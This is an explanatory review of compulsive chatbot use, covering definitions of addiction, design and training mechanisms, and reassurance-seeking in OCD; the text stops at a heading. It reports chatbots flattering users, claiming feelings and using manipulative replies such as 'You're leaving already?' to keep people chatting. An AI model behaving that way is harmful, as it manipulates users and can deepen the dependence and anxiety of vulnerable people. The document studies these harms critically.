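# Compulsive Use of General-Purpose AI Chatbots: Susceptible People and the Problem of Defining Risk Groups

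## What counts as compulsive use, dependence or addiction?

General-purpose AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are conversational programs built for many tasks, such as writing, coding, study, advice and conversation. Companion chatbots, including Replika and Character.AI, are sold mainly for friendship, romance or role-play. Some users of both kinds report that they cannot stop using them. Research on the problem is new. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found three from 2023, 13 from 2024 and 21 from 2025, although they ran their search in July 2025. Researchers want to know whether a general-purpose chatbot can cause or sustain compulsive use in people prone to it, and whether those people can be identified beforehand. Both answers depend on what counts as a case, and researchers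 do not agree on that.

A hypothetical but ordinary user shows why compulsive use is hard to define. A doctoral student has ChatGPT open for about five hours a day. She uses it to correct code, summarise papers and understand a blood test, and late in the evening she talks to it about a quarrel with her supervisor. She gets restless when the service goes down. Twice this term she has resolved to close it at ten and continued past midnight, but her thesis is on schedule.

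A student's supervisor would probably call her heavy chatbot use diligence. A friend who saw her during an outage might call it dependence, and a clinician who heard about her broken resolutions to cut back would at least ask about addiction. Treating a diligent student as an addict takes away a tool she works with and gives her a reason to think she is ill, while mistaking addiction for diligence leaves an addict without help. The label also determines whom a survey counts, and so how large the problem looks to a company or legislature deciding whether to act.

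### Five terms for one habit

| Term | Meaning | What would make it fit the student |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use | Repeated use that a person has tried and failed to limit, although it does them harm | The broken resolutions count, but the late nights must also be doing her harm |
| Compulsion | In obsessive-compulsive disorder, a repeated act that a person performs to relieve the anxiety an intrusive thought brings | She asks about the same blood test dozens of times because the fear of leukaemia keeps coming back |
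| Dependence | Relying on the chatbot and being distressed without it, with or without loss of control or other harm | Real distress during an outage is enough |
| Problematic use | Use that goes with distress or impairment, whether or not it amounts to a disorder | The late nights make her miserable, or cost her mornings in the laboratory |
| Behavioural addiction | A disorder of lost control over an activity, without a drug, that persists and impairs a person's life | She keeps failing to cut down for many months, and her work, health or relationships suffer |

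Compulsive use is different from a compulsion. The World Health Organization (WHO) lists obsessive-compulsive disorders and addictive behaviours in separate blocks of its classification of diseases, *ICD-11 MMS* (2020). Addictive behaviours are rewarding, at least at first, whereas people perform compulsions to get rid of dread. People could use a chatbot in either way, going to it for company or for reassurance.

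Dependence is the mildest of these terms. In *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, Vasiliu (2026), a psychiatrist in Bucharest, describes it as psychological reliance, with frequent use and a perceived need, but not necessarily loss of control or clear functional impairment (measurable damage to work, study, sleep, health or relationships). Vasiliu arranges the terms as a pyramid, with problematic use at the base, dependence above it and addiction at the top, each level containing the one below. The pyramid does not quite fit the definitions, because problematic use already requires distress or impairment, but the student could rely on ChatGPT for her code and suffer nothing worse than an hour's unease during an outage. It seems safer to treat dependence and harm as separate questions.

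She also depends on the chatbot for different things. She needs it for help with code, which is dependence for tasks, and for the late-night conversations, which is emotional reliance, or dependence on the chatbot for comfort or company. She could stop needing it for one and still need it for the other.

The research literature does not clearly distinguish these terms. Most of the studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed set out to investigate dependence, but some defined it as addiction, some as overreliance and some as compulsive use. Eight gave no explicit definition. Two of the papers, both from 2025, contradict each other. One describes AI dependency as a recognised form of behavioural addiction, while the other describes dependence as generally less severe than addiction. The reviewers sorted the studies into three strands, which can overlap: addiction or compulsive use, delegating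 one's thinking to AI, and emotional dependence. Questionnaires sometimes combine these strands in one score. One asks students whether they find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT and also whether it "is like an intimate friend", so a user who has lost control and a user who is only fond of the program can get similar scores.

### What the diagnostic manuals recognise

Clinicians work mainly from two manuals: WHO's International Classification of Diseases, now in its eleventh revision (ICD-11), and the American Psychiatric Association's Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders, whose current edition is the DSM-5-TR.

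In the ICD-11, WHO names two disorders due to addictive behaviours, gambling disorder and gaming disorder. Gaming disorder is the nearest model for a chatbot disorder, since it too concerns a legal and popular use of a computer. The January 2026 text, which appears in Find-A-Code's *6C51 Gaming disorder* (2026), a page on a medical-coding site, describes a persistent or recurrent pattern with three signs:

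1. impaired control over gaming, for instance over when to start, how often to play, for how long and when to stop;
2. a rising priority for gaming, until it comes before other interests and daily activities;
3. continued or escalating play despite negative consequences.

A diagnosis requires more than the signs. In WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pattern must cause significant impairment in personal, family, social, educational, occupational or other important areas of life, and would normally have been evident for at least 12 months. Under the full text, marked distress can take the place of impairment, and a clinician can shorten the 12 months if the symptoms are severe and the person meets every other requirement. The allowance for distress matters for someone who is unhappy about a habit but still gets their work done.

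If "gaming" is replaced with "chatbot use", the student more or less shows the first sign. The second is hard to apply at all, because much of her chatbot use is work on her thesis and so does not compete with it for her time as a game would. The third depends on whether her late nights have done any damage that she knows about and ignores. Her use has also lasted only one term, well short of a year.

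The American Psychiatric Association is more cautious. According to Vasiliu, its DSM-5-TR recognises gambling disorder but lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs further study. The proposed criteria require five of nine symptoms within a year, including preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, failed attempts to stop, and playing to escape a bad mood.

Neither manual lists a chatbot disorder. Under addictive behaviours, WHO's *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* (2024) lists gambling, gaming and two residual categories, and Find-A-Code's *Disorders due to addictive behaviours* (2025) lists the same four for the 2025 version. WHO updated ICD-11 again in February 2026. In a review published three months later, Vasiliu still found no established disorder of chatbot use in either manual.

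Potenza (2025), in *Online Behavioral Addictions*, suggests that clinicians may consider problematic social media use as an "other specified disorder due to addictive behaviours", a residual category. A clinician could in principle use the same category for a chatbot user, but the code would record only that clinician's judgement, not WHO's acceptance of the condition.

Compulsive chatbot use could be an illness even though the diagnostic manuals do not list it. WHO added gaming disorder after reviews of the evidence, agreement among experts from different regions, and the growth of treatment programmes in many parts of the world. Compulsive chatbot use does not yet have comparable support. Vasiliu found no evidence-based treatment for it, and some researchers dispute that chatbot addiction exists.

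### Six components and a stricter test

There is no official definition, so many researchers borrow one from the psychologist Mark Griffiths. In *The biopsychosocial approach to addiction*, Griffiths (2005) argues that every addiction, with or without a drug, has the same six components. Salience means that the activity has become the most important thing in a person's life and dominates their thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Mood modification is the buzz or numbing escape they get from it. Tolerance means needing more of the activity to get the same effect. Withdrawal is the unpleasant feelings or physical symptoms that follow when the person stops or suddenly cuts down. Conflict can be with other people, or within a person who wants to cut down but finds they cannot. Relapse means returning to the old pattern after a period of control.

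Griffiths uses the term "reverse salience" for when people become preoccupied with an activity because they can't do it. In his example, smokers can carry cigarettes with them and smoke while going about their day, so smoking need not fill their thoughts. On a 24-hour flight, however, a cigarette becomes the most important thing in the world to them. The idea suits chatbots well because they also fit alongside other activities, so a heavy user may notice no preoccupation until the service fails.

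Griffiths counts someone as addicted only if all six components are present. Someone who stops without ill effect, or whose habit conflicts with nothing else in life, is therefore not addicted. Griffiths also distinguishes addictions, which take away from life, from enthusiasms, which add to it. The student has mood modification, an inner conflict and some sign of relapse. Her restlessness may or may not amount to withdrawal, but nothing suggests tolerance, so she is not addicted by this test.

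A survey might still classify her as addicted. Griffiths (2017), in *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities*, complains that the many questionnaires built on the model set their cut-off scores below all six components, so most published prevalence rates are probably too high.

Some of the components may also reflect engagement rather than addiction. *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming* (Ballou and Van Rooij, 2021) describes earlier research on heavy computer use in which tolerance, euphoria and preoccupation clustered together as "engagement", while conflict, withdrawal and relapse clustered as "addiction". Other researchers later found the same split among gamers. In one gaming sample, 77.3% of people endorsed the item on preoccupation, and it is very unlikely that three quarters of them were ill. *Salience and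 tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* extends the objection to two widely used social media scales. The problem is likely to be worse with a tool for work, because someone learning what a useful program can do will naturally think about it often and use it more each month.

The practical effect may be smaller than one would expect from the argument. When Ballou and Van Rooij compared five gaming questionnaires on 424 Dutch and Flemish players, adding the engagement items did not meaningfully strengthen or obscure the link between disordered gaming and poor well-being. But this result describes averages, and the specific items a student ticks still matter a good deal when deciding whether she has a disorder.

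Daniel Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues proposed a stricter definition in 2017, because they thought that researchers were turning common behaviour into illness. They require significant and persistent functional impairment, and they also refuse the label on any of four grounds:

- another disorder, such as depression or an impulse-control disorder, explains the behaviour better;
- the impairment comes from an activity that the person has wilfully chosen, as in high-level sport;
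- the person is in a long spell of intense involvement that takes time from other things but causes no significant impairment or distress;
- the behaviour is a way of coping.

The third ground excludes the student as described. The fourth might also exclude her, if she is using the evening conversations to get through a bad term.

Griffiths replied that hardly any drug users would pass these tests either. Many people drink to cope or because they are depressed, and almost everyone takes the first drink willingly. Partly in response, *Behavioural addiction open definition 2.0* (Billieux, van Rooij, Heeren and colleagues, 2017), which Kardefelt-Winther co-wrote, narrowed the fourth ground to temporary coping expected after a common stress or loss. Under the new wording, a month of late-night chatbot conversations after a bereavement is still not an addiction, but years of them might be. The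 group kept the second ground to protect hobbies and passions that people largely control, and argued that a choice stops being wilful once a person loses control. They also doubted that tolerance and withdrawal mean much outside drug use, because outside it the words may only describe wanting to do more of something and not wanting to give it up.

The first ground, that another condition better explains the behaviour, is the most awkward to apply to chatbots. The people of most concern are those with an existing condition that makes them more susceptible, such as a depressed man who talks to a chatbot all night. If depression better explains his behaviour, he has no behavioural addiction under the strict definition, and a clinician would have good reason to treat the depression first. Yet the chatbot may still be making him worse. The strict definition is therefore a reasonable guard against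 overdiagnosis, but it is not a test of whether a product harms people, and a company that cited it to show that its users were safe would be misusing it.

### Why a general-purpose chatbot is an awkward case

Abstinence is the obvious remedy for many addictions, but giving up a general-purpose chatbot would often do more harm than the habit itself. While a person with gaming disorder who gives up games loses a pastime, a student who gives up ChatGPT loses coding help, summaries and a source of health information along with the late-night conversations. Vasiliu makes a similar point about older technology. A public relations specialist has to be on social networks every day, so daily use has little diagnostic value.

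One case in Vasiliu's review shows what a clinician can do instead. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression, but no earlier addictive tendencies, gave ChatGPT the identity of an idol he admired. Through role-play he created five virtual lovers, all based on her, and spent around two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered, and he reported rumination and considerable stress. He and his psychiatrist agreed to change the role-play rather than ban it. He replaced the lovers with two characters who resembled caring sisters, ruled out romantic themes, and improved gradually over the next ten days. A single patient with a very short follow-up is weak evidence for the treatment. The case is better evidence that hours of use are a poor measure of harm, because two hours a day visibly harmed him, while the student's five may be harmless.

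The distinction between general-purpose and companion chatbots is also unreliable. It describes what companies sell, and this man had made a companion out of a general-purpose product. Dagnino and colleagues note that people who start using AI for practical purposes may become emotionally engaged without realizing it. On a companion app, the risky part can at least be a separate feature. The company behind Replika was able to remove erotic role-play, which left many users grieving and angry. In ChatGPT, the student enters her code and describes her quarrel with her supervisor in the same text box, so the risky use is not a separate feature.

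This is an argument for judging particular uses rather than the whole product. Vasiliu recounts that researchers have partly made this shift for the internet, where "internet addiction" has been giving way to narrower problems such as gaming or shopping. Even so, it is hard to write one rule for everything people do with a chatbot. Vasiliu tentatively proposes four signs of problematic use: loss of control, functional impairment, emotional reliance, and persistence despite known harm. All four fit a man who cannot stop talking to his virtual lovers. A programmer who stays up until four every night asking for one more version of an app, has tried to stop, and is about to lose a job over it shows every sign except emotional reliance. Vasiliu does not specify how many signs a person needs.

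## How could a general-purpose chatbot foster compulsive use?

Researchers have proposed several ways chatbots might foster compulsive use, most of them borrowed from research on drugs, gambling and social media. They have tested few of these on chatbot users.

In 2025, M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon of the University of British Columbia inspected the interfaces of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Replika, and compared them with research on addiction. According to *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* (Iyer, 2025), they identified four "dark addiction patterns": replies that vary unpredictably, replies that appear immediately with some visual effect, notifications, and empathetic agreement. A dark pattern is a design that steers people against their own interests. Shen and Yoon argued that these patterns could trigger the release of dopamine, a chemical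 messenger in the brain, but this part of their argument is a hypothesis because they did not measure dopamine.

### Wanting and liking

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) distinguishes wanting, the drive to seek an experience, from liking, the pleasure taken in it, and attributes wanting to dopamine. The common description of dopamine as the chemical of pleasure therefore oversimplifies the hypothesis. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions never voluntarily ate or drank, but they still licked their lips when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Parkinson's patients, who are short of dopamine, rate the taste of milkshakes normally. Among those who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors, up to 45% may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet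 use.

Wanting and liking usually go together. According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated but intermittent use of a drug can separate the two, because in susceptible people the dopamine system reacts more and more strongly to anything associated with the drug. Their wanting grows while their liking stays the same or declines, and the change can last for years after they stop. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more.

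A chatbot user's trigger might be a bad mood or an open browser tab. The doctoral student who keeps breaking her resolution to stop at ten might feel drawn to another late conversation without expecting to enjoy it much. But Robinson and Berridge devised the theory to explain drug addiction. They now think it also fits some behavioural addictions, though the brain scans they describe are of people with compulsive gambling, binge eating or compulsive sexual behaviour, not of chatbot users.

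The closest evidence on chatbots comes from a month-long trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). People grew more attached to a relationship-seeking model (one that invites a bond, for instance by claiming feelings) even as they enjoyed it less. This resembles a separation of wanting from liking, but the measures were mostly questionnaires, and sadness at saying goodbye differs from the cue-driven urge in the drug research.

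### Seven possible hooks

A chatbot could foster compulsive use by giving people most of what they ask for within seconds. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about people's own addictive use. They concluded that the main attraction was getting exactly what one wants with minimal effort, which they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon. One person wrote that the thought of going back to Google was unsettling because blog posts take so long to get to the point.

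If speed fosters compulsive use, people should return less often to a chatbot that makes them wait. The Reddit study could not test this because it had no comparison group of people who enjoy the same speed but stop when they like. Only two entries pointed specifically to instant feedback. Shen and Yoon's related point about visual effects is weaker still. Five of their eight chatbots displayed replies word by word and two faded them in, and Shen and Yoon compared these effects to the graphics on a slot machine. But a language model generates text piece by piece, so displaying it as it comes also saves people a wait.

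**Variable quality.** The same question can get an excellent answer one time and a mediocre one the next. Shen and Yoon compare this to a slot machine, and there is good evidence from animals that uncertainty strengthens wanting. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that were more attracted to a signal followed by food half the time than to one always followed by food. Vasiliu adds that an almost satisfactory reply may work like a gambler's near miss. A programmer who stays up asking for one more version of an app would be a likely example of these effects.

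Elsewhere in the same review, though, Vasiliu contrasts chatbots with social media because a chatbot's response is guaranteed. Both points can be true, since a reply always comes but may not be good. The comparison with gambling is still flawed, because a programmer can learn from a bad reply and reword the request, so trying again is often sensible, whereas someone at a slot machine can only pull again. A proper test would give one group steady answers and another group erratic answers of the same average quality, and count how often each came back. If the slot-machine account is right, chatbots should also become less habit-forming as they become more reliable. People may also just give up on an erratic tool.

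**Relief from bad moods.** According to compensatory internet use theory, which Kardefelt-Winther proposed in 2014, people go online to escape problems or meet needs they cannot meet elsewhere, and they keep doing so because the problems persist. The theory implies that distress should come before heavy use, and that people who use a chatbot to escape should be more at risk than people who use it to get things done.

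*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health afterwards. Vasiliu reports from the same study that the motives of escape and social contact helped explain the link between distress and later dependence, while entertainment and practical use did not. Following people over time gives better evidence than a single survey, although something else in the adolescents' lives could have caused both the distress and the dependence. The findings suggest that a chatbot is more likely to sustain a problem than to start one. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder also get brief relief when they ask a chatbot for reassurance.

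**Social reward.** *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?* (Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali, 2025) argues that a bond with ChatGPT offers large social rewards for little effort. ChatGPT gives every question a serious answer, can refer back to earlier conversations, and is more predictable than a friend. The paper makes a theoretical argument and reports no experiment. If it is right, compulsive use should be associated more with emotional attachment than with usefulness. Vasiliu describes a survey of 364 users in which emotional attachment was associated with addiction, while attachment to the chatbot's practical functions was not. People who thought the chatbot humanlike and empathetic were also more emotionally attached to it. The survey cannot show which came first, and heavy use may lead people to see more empathy in a chatbot.

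A chatbot can attract people who know it is not a person. In three of the entries that Shen and colleagues analysed, people valued the chatbot because they could not hurt it. One said that they always risked disappointing a real person or saying the wrong thing.

**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. Shen and colleagues linked agreeableness to addictive use in 13 entries, including one from a person with low self-esteem who got hooked on constant compliments. Nagata and colleagues cite experimental findings that even one interaction with a sycophantic AI made people surer of themselves and less willing to accept responsibility in a conflict with someone else. These findings concern judgement, not how often people return, but they suggest an indirect route to compulsive use. If the student's chatbot keeps agreeing that her supervisor is unreasonable, she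 is less likely to make up with him. We can infer that she then keeps the problem that sends her to the chatbot each night.

**No natural stopping point.** Films end and friends eventually want to go to bed, which gives people a cue to stop. Shen and colleagues argue that chatbots remove such cues, because there is always another topic and each reply encourages another message. Yankouskaya and colleagues add that people may enter a state of flow, becoming so absorbed that they lose track of time. If the lack of a stopping point matters, adding one should help people leave when they meant to. 404 Media, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI has introduced pop-up nudges. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which is a reason to worry about long sessions but does not show that they lead to compulsive use.

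**Invitations to return or stay.** Character.AI's chatbots can start conversations, and the company emails users to tell them. Shen and Yoon suggest that people learn to treat such messages as a sign of reward, as they do with social media notifications. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024), a review, classes phone notifications from social agents as "nagging". A chatbot may also end its reply with a question or an offer to do more. An offer to turn a summary into slides may be useful, but it also gives the user a reason to stay. Researchers could test the effect of notifications and closing questions by removing them for some users and seeing whether those users used the chatbot less.

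*The sneaky ways AI chatbots keep you hooked* describes experiments with 3,300 adults in which manipulative chatbot replies, such as "You're leaving already?", prolonged conversations after an attempted goodbye by as much as 14 times. This is direct evidence that a few words can keep people in a chat they were about to leave. It does not show that they came back the next day or lost control of their use over months. The researchers said the apps might not rely on dopamine-driven rewards at all.

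### How the pieces could fit together in one person

These mechanisms do not explain why some people develop compulsive use and others do not. The psychologist Matthias Brand and his colleagues developed the I-PACE model (Interaction of Person-Affect-Cognition-Execution) to account for this difference in internet use and other behavioural addictions. In the model, a person's existing traits affect how they feel and think when something reminds them of the activity, and those reactions affect whether they can resist it.

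The student could pass through the four parts as follows, if her habit got worse:

1. **Person.** She has moved to a new city for her doctorate, has few friends there and has always worried about what people think of her. These traits make a problem more likely, but do not make one inevitable.
2. **Affect.** She comes home upset about the quarrel. ChatGPT is already open because she has been using it for code, and seeing it gives her an urge to talk.
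3. **Cognition.** She expects to feel better, because she did last time. *Internet-Communication Disorder*, an earlier paper on the model, describes such expectations of relief from problems or loneliness as a link between a person's traits and their internet use. She also tells herself that after a day like this she deserves ten minutes.
4. **Execution.** She has resolved to close the program at ten, but she is tired and her self-control is poor. She carries on until one.

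The conversation is pleasant, which Brand's group calls gratification, and it makes her less upset, which they call compensation. Both make her more likely to do it again. As she repeats the cycle, the open chat window becomes harder to resist and her control weakens further. The lost sleep makes her mornings harder and her work worse, which annoys her supervisor more and leaves her with more distress to relieve in the evening.

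In *Current interpretations of the I-PACE model of behavioral addictions*, Brand, Müller and colleagues (2025) corrected a common reading of their own model. They had seemed to suggest that people begin for pleasure and end up acting only for relief. They now think that both motives matter throughout, and that relief gradually becomes more important, though the balance fluctuates. They also emphasise that a person whose use is risky may return to harmless use or stay at the same level for a long time. The student's thesis is still on schedule, so she has reached the risky stage at most.

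Some evidence supports the model. The Erwin L. Hahn Institute's *The Stages of Internet Addiction* (2026) describes a study of over 800 people that supported three linked processes, "feels better", "must do" and "can't stop", and could predict the course of an addiction over several months. Brand is affiliated with the institute, and the study was about internet use in general. *The relationship between challenge-hindrance stressors and AI dependence among art students* recounts how researchers have begun to apply I-PACE to dependence on AI. But the model is so broad that almost any heavy user's story can fit it, and Brand and colleagues call the field's current models preliminary and speculative at some points. I-PACE also describes the user in much more detail than the product. A psychologist can use it to see where the student might break the cycle, perhaps by doing her coding in a separate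 program, but a company cannot use it to determine how much its chatbot contributed.

### How training could do this by accident

A chatbot could become habit-forming by design or by accident. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) explain how a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, can produce sycophancy as a side effect. People score a sample of the model's replies, and the developers adjust the model to produce more replies like those that scored well. But people tend to prefer information that confirms what they already believe or leads to a comforting conclusion, so a model can get good scores by agreeing with them.

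Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a consistent habit in the model. Suppose raters see two replies to the student's account of her quarrel, and 55 out of 100 prefer the one that takes her side. None of them asked for flattery, but if the developers reward the model only for winning such comparisons, the model will earn the most reward by taking her side every time.

Dohnány and colleagues call this proxy failure, meaning that developers want replies that are good for people but optimise a score that only partly measures how good they are. In one study they cite, training meant to make chatbots more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and validate incorrect beliefs.

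The problem is made worse because a rater judges a reply or a short conversation, while the student may talk to the model every night for a term. Kirk and colleagues found that short-term preferences, like those developers typically use in training, overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. They also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. Preference training could explain the trend, but so could companies deliberately giving their models warmer personalities.

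The first part of this argument, that ratings lead to sycophancy, is well supported. It is less certain that sycophancy makes people return more often, and nobody has shown that it makes their use compulsive. A company's lack of intent stops being an excuse once it knows that its training produced the sycophancy, because leaving it in is then a choice.

### The model, the product and the business

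The risks come from both the model and the design of the interface, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American policy group (CDT, 2026). Sycophancy, claims to have feelings and questions at the end of replies come mainly from the model. Notifications, word-by-word display and the pop-up that tells a user to take a break are part of the product around it. Memory involves both, since the product stores earlier conversations and the model uses them in its replies.

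Whether a feature belongs to the product or to the underlying model affects how easily a company can change it. A company can switch off notifications in an afternoon, but it may have to retrain a sycophantic model, which could change the behaviour of everything built on it. Character.AI's account-deletion message, which warns users that they will lose "the love that we shared", is part of the product, and an editor could rewrite it. Model behaviour is also harder to check because it varies between conversations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that DarkBench, a test for manipulative behaviour, identified dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. The test measures what models write, so it does not show how the conversations affected users.

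A company's incentives depend partly on how it makes money. With a flat monthly subscription, a user who sends 300 messages a day pays the same as one who sends ten, but costs more to serve, so the company would prefer people to use the chatbot less as long as they renew. But people renew subscriptions they feel they cannot do without, so the company can still profit from dependence. If it also sells expensive plans with higher limits, it gains from heavy use too.

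Advertising gives a company a more direct reason to prolong conversations, because each extra minute is another chance to show an advertisement. This is an inference from how the company makes money, and a company may resist the incentive, for instance to protect its reputation. Researchers could test for the effect by comparing how often the same chatbot ends its replies with a question before and after its owner introduces advertising.

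### Slot machines, games and feeds

The case against chatbots relies heavily on comparisons with older products, and they differ in ways that matter.

| Product | What people want from it | How the reward comes | What ends a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machine | Money, and later a chance to win back losses | Immediately but at random, and most plays lose | Running out of money, or deciding to leave |
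| Video game | Achievement, competition and mastery | As the player improves and progresses | The end of a match or level, although another is ready |
| Social media feed | Entertainment and approval from others | Unpredictably, and partly from other people | Usually nothing in the feed itself |
| General-purpose chatbot | An answer, a finished piece of work or company | Almost always immediately, but with varying quality | Finishing the task, if there is one |

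A chatbot is less like a slot machine than like a game or social media. Its users have no losses to chase, because they do not lose money on each attempt, and they usually get something close to what they asked for. Games are a better comparison for the programmer, who improves with practice and can always try for a better version. Vasiliu points out that a chatbot's attention is individual and intimate, while social media involves many people. Social media is therefore not as close a comparison for the student's late-night conversations as it may seem. Vasiliu thinks personal dialogue with a chatbot may reinforce use in a way that older products do not. This is plausible, but evidence that gambling is addictive does not show that it is true.

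The last row of the table also contains a serious objection: a chatbot usually finishes the task, and the user leaves. The student asks why her code fails, gets a correction, and closes the window. A better chatbot would let her close it sooner. Research on task use supports this. Nagata and colleagues report that using AI for learning, productivity or information is generally unrelated to poor mental health, and is sometimes associated with better mental health. In the Reddit study, only 13 cases involved compulsive searching for answers, compared with 211 involving role-play or companionship.

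But some uses have no end point. The student can discuss a quarrel indefinitely, whereas she can tell whether her code runs. Even a finished task can lead to another, because the programmer has little reason to call any version of an app final when requesting a new one takes a minute. Some of the Reddit users went from one question to the next while trying to convince themselves they were being productive, and one repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats but still could not stop. The objection is a good reason not to worry about most practical use, but it does not cover people who go to the same chatbot for comfort or who keep finding one more thing to ask.

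## Can a chatbot feed the compulsions of obsessive-compulsive disorder?

Some people who keep asking a chatbot questions have obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). They have compulsions in the clinical sense, which are acts that relieve the anxiety of an intrusive thought, and asking for reassurance can be one of them. About 2.3% of Americans have OCD at some point in their lives, according to *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026).

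### The reassurance cycle and its treatment

A man with OCD might open the door of a public toilet and think, "What if I've caught HIV from the handle?" Frightened, he asks his wife whether that is possible. She says no, and he feels better. Within an hour he remembers a paper cut, the doubt returns, and he asks her again.

The relief strengthens the habit because people tend to repeat whatever stops an unpleasant feeling, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. Asking also keeps him from learning what would have happened otherwise. When he stays well, he can credit the checking, so door handles seem as dangerous as before. His wife's answers settle one question at a time, but his underlying difficulty is tolerating even slight uncertainty.

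Exposure and response prevention (ERP), the best-supported psychological treatment for OCD, works on that difficulty directly. The man would touch the handle on purpose, and then neither wash nor ask anyone whether he was safe. He might predict that the fear will last all night and that he won't cope. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) explains that exposure builds a competing memory of safety rather than erasing the old fear, and that the patient learns from the gap between what he predicted and what happened. If his wife reassures him after two minutes, he can't find out whether his prediction was right.

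Therapists withhold reassurance and often ask the family to do the same. When relatives answer repeated questions or help with avoidance, symptoms often get worse and treatment tends to work less well.

### How a chatbot differs from a relative, a search engine or a forum

A relative asked for reassurance hesitates, knows only so much, and gets tired of the question, so a person with OCD has to make do with whatever certainty the answer contains. With a chatbot, they can reword the question or regenerate the reply until it fits their doubt exactly. Zaboski and colleagues compare this to experiments in which herring gull chicks pecked harder at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's real one. They suggest that a chatbot may likewise be an exaggerated version of the reassurance people get from each other. They don't think AI is unique in this, since a person who answered instantly, confidently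 and without limit would do the same harm.

People can also use a search engine as often as they like. Clinicians use the word cyberchondria for repeated health searches that leave people more distressed, and *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* cites a pooled correlation of 0.63 between cyberchondria and health anxiety. But a web page is written for a general reader and doesn't address this man's paper cut. One person whose post Barkhuff analysed found Google reassuring too, but less specific than ChatGPT, and added that using ChatGPT this way "feels like an addiction". Lisa Levine, a psychologist who treats OCD, made the same point to Vox in *ChatGPT and OCD are a dangerous combo* (2025), and expected chatbots to replace Googling as a compulsion. Search engines now also show AI answers above their results, and another person in Barkhuff's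 sample picked up new obsessions from them.

Strangers on a forum may reassure someone as readily as a relative would, but their replies take time. Other members can also see that he asked the same question yesterday, and some object. Barkhuff found several posts on an OCD forum warning other members not to use AI for reassurance.

With a chatbot, usually nobody else sees the repetition. One poster thought their friends saw an improvement because the poster had stopped annoying them, when the same thoughts were now going to ChatGPT. Friars and Flynn (2025), two psychiatrists in Dublin, point out in *Generative AI and reassurance-seeking in OCD* that chatbots give none of the social cues that "enough is enough", and suggest that clinicians ask about chatbot use when assessing someone for OCD. One advantage of a chatbot over a relative is that it usually keeps a written record, which a patient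 could show to a therapist.

### Ten questions about a door handle

Suppose the man asks a chatbot instead of his wife, at eleven at night, whether people can catch HIV from a door handle. The chatbot correctly answers that they can't, because the virus does not survive long outside the body and does not pass through unbroken skin. He asks what would happen if there was blood on the handle, and then whether his paper cut matters. Each time, the chatbot explains why the risk is still negligible.

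His fourth question is whether "negligible" means zero. An honest reply is that almost no risk can be proved to be exactly zero, which is about the worst thing he could read. He then asks about fresh blood, about having rubbed his eye, and about a reddish mark that he half remembers and that may have been rust. The chatbot gently replies that it has no information about the mark. He asks whether he should have a test. He doesn't need one for touching a handle, but a clinic would probably do one if it would put his mind at rest. His ninth question is whether a test could miss such a recent infection, and it could, for several weeks. He then asks whether, given all this, he is definitely safe.

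Those replies were all kind, and a doctor could have approved every one. But the man has now practised asking ten times and been rewarded with a little relief almost every time. Some of the replies also gave him material for the next question. He started with a door handle and ended with a test to arrange and several weeks in which he could not trust the result. His wife would probably have stopped answering and gone to sleep after the third question. Someone who graded the replies separately would miss the harm, because it comes from the series.

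A teaching case from the SODP Learning Collaborative on Patient AI Use describes much the same thing over a longer period. Ashton was about ten when his father had skin cancer. By 15, when he began ERP, he was spending about three hours a day checking his skin. He improved steadily over the first year but got worse at 17. He eventually told his psychologist that for two months he had been secretly uploading photographs of marks on his skin to an AI and asking whether they looked cancerous. The replies, which were "clinically measured and medically reasonable" according to the case notes, suggested that the marks were not obviously concerning, but his relief never lasted.

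Ashton was not emotionally attached to the chatbot. He compared it to a Google search, and when his clinician asked whether he saw it as a friend, he said he "wasn't stupid". So his compulsive use did not depend on the social bond that may keep other heavy users coming back.

Zaboski and colleagues worry that a sycophantic model could make matters worse by going along with the man's fear and listing unlikely ways he might have been infected. But a blunter model might not help him. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes "Hailey", a woman in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety and depression rather than OCD. She asked ChatGPT whether her emails sounded aggressive, whether a new partner was losing interest, and whether a graduate school should have replied by now. She knew that chatbots flatter people and told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat anything,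 but she still asked it, "Are you just saying that?"

### How good the evidence is

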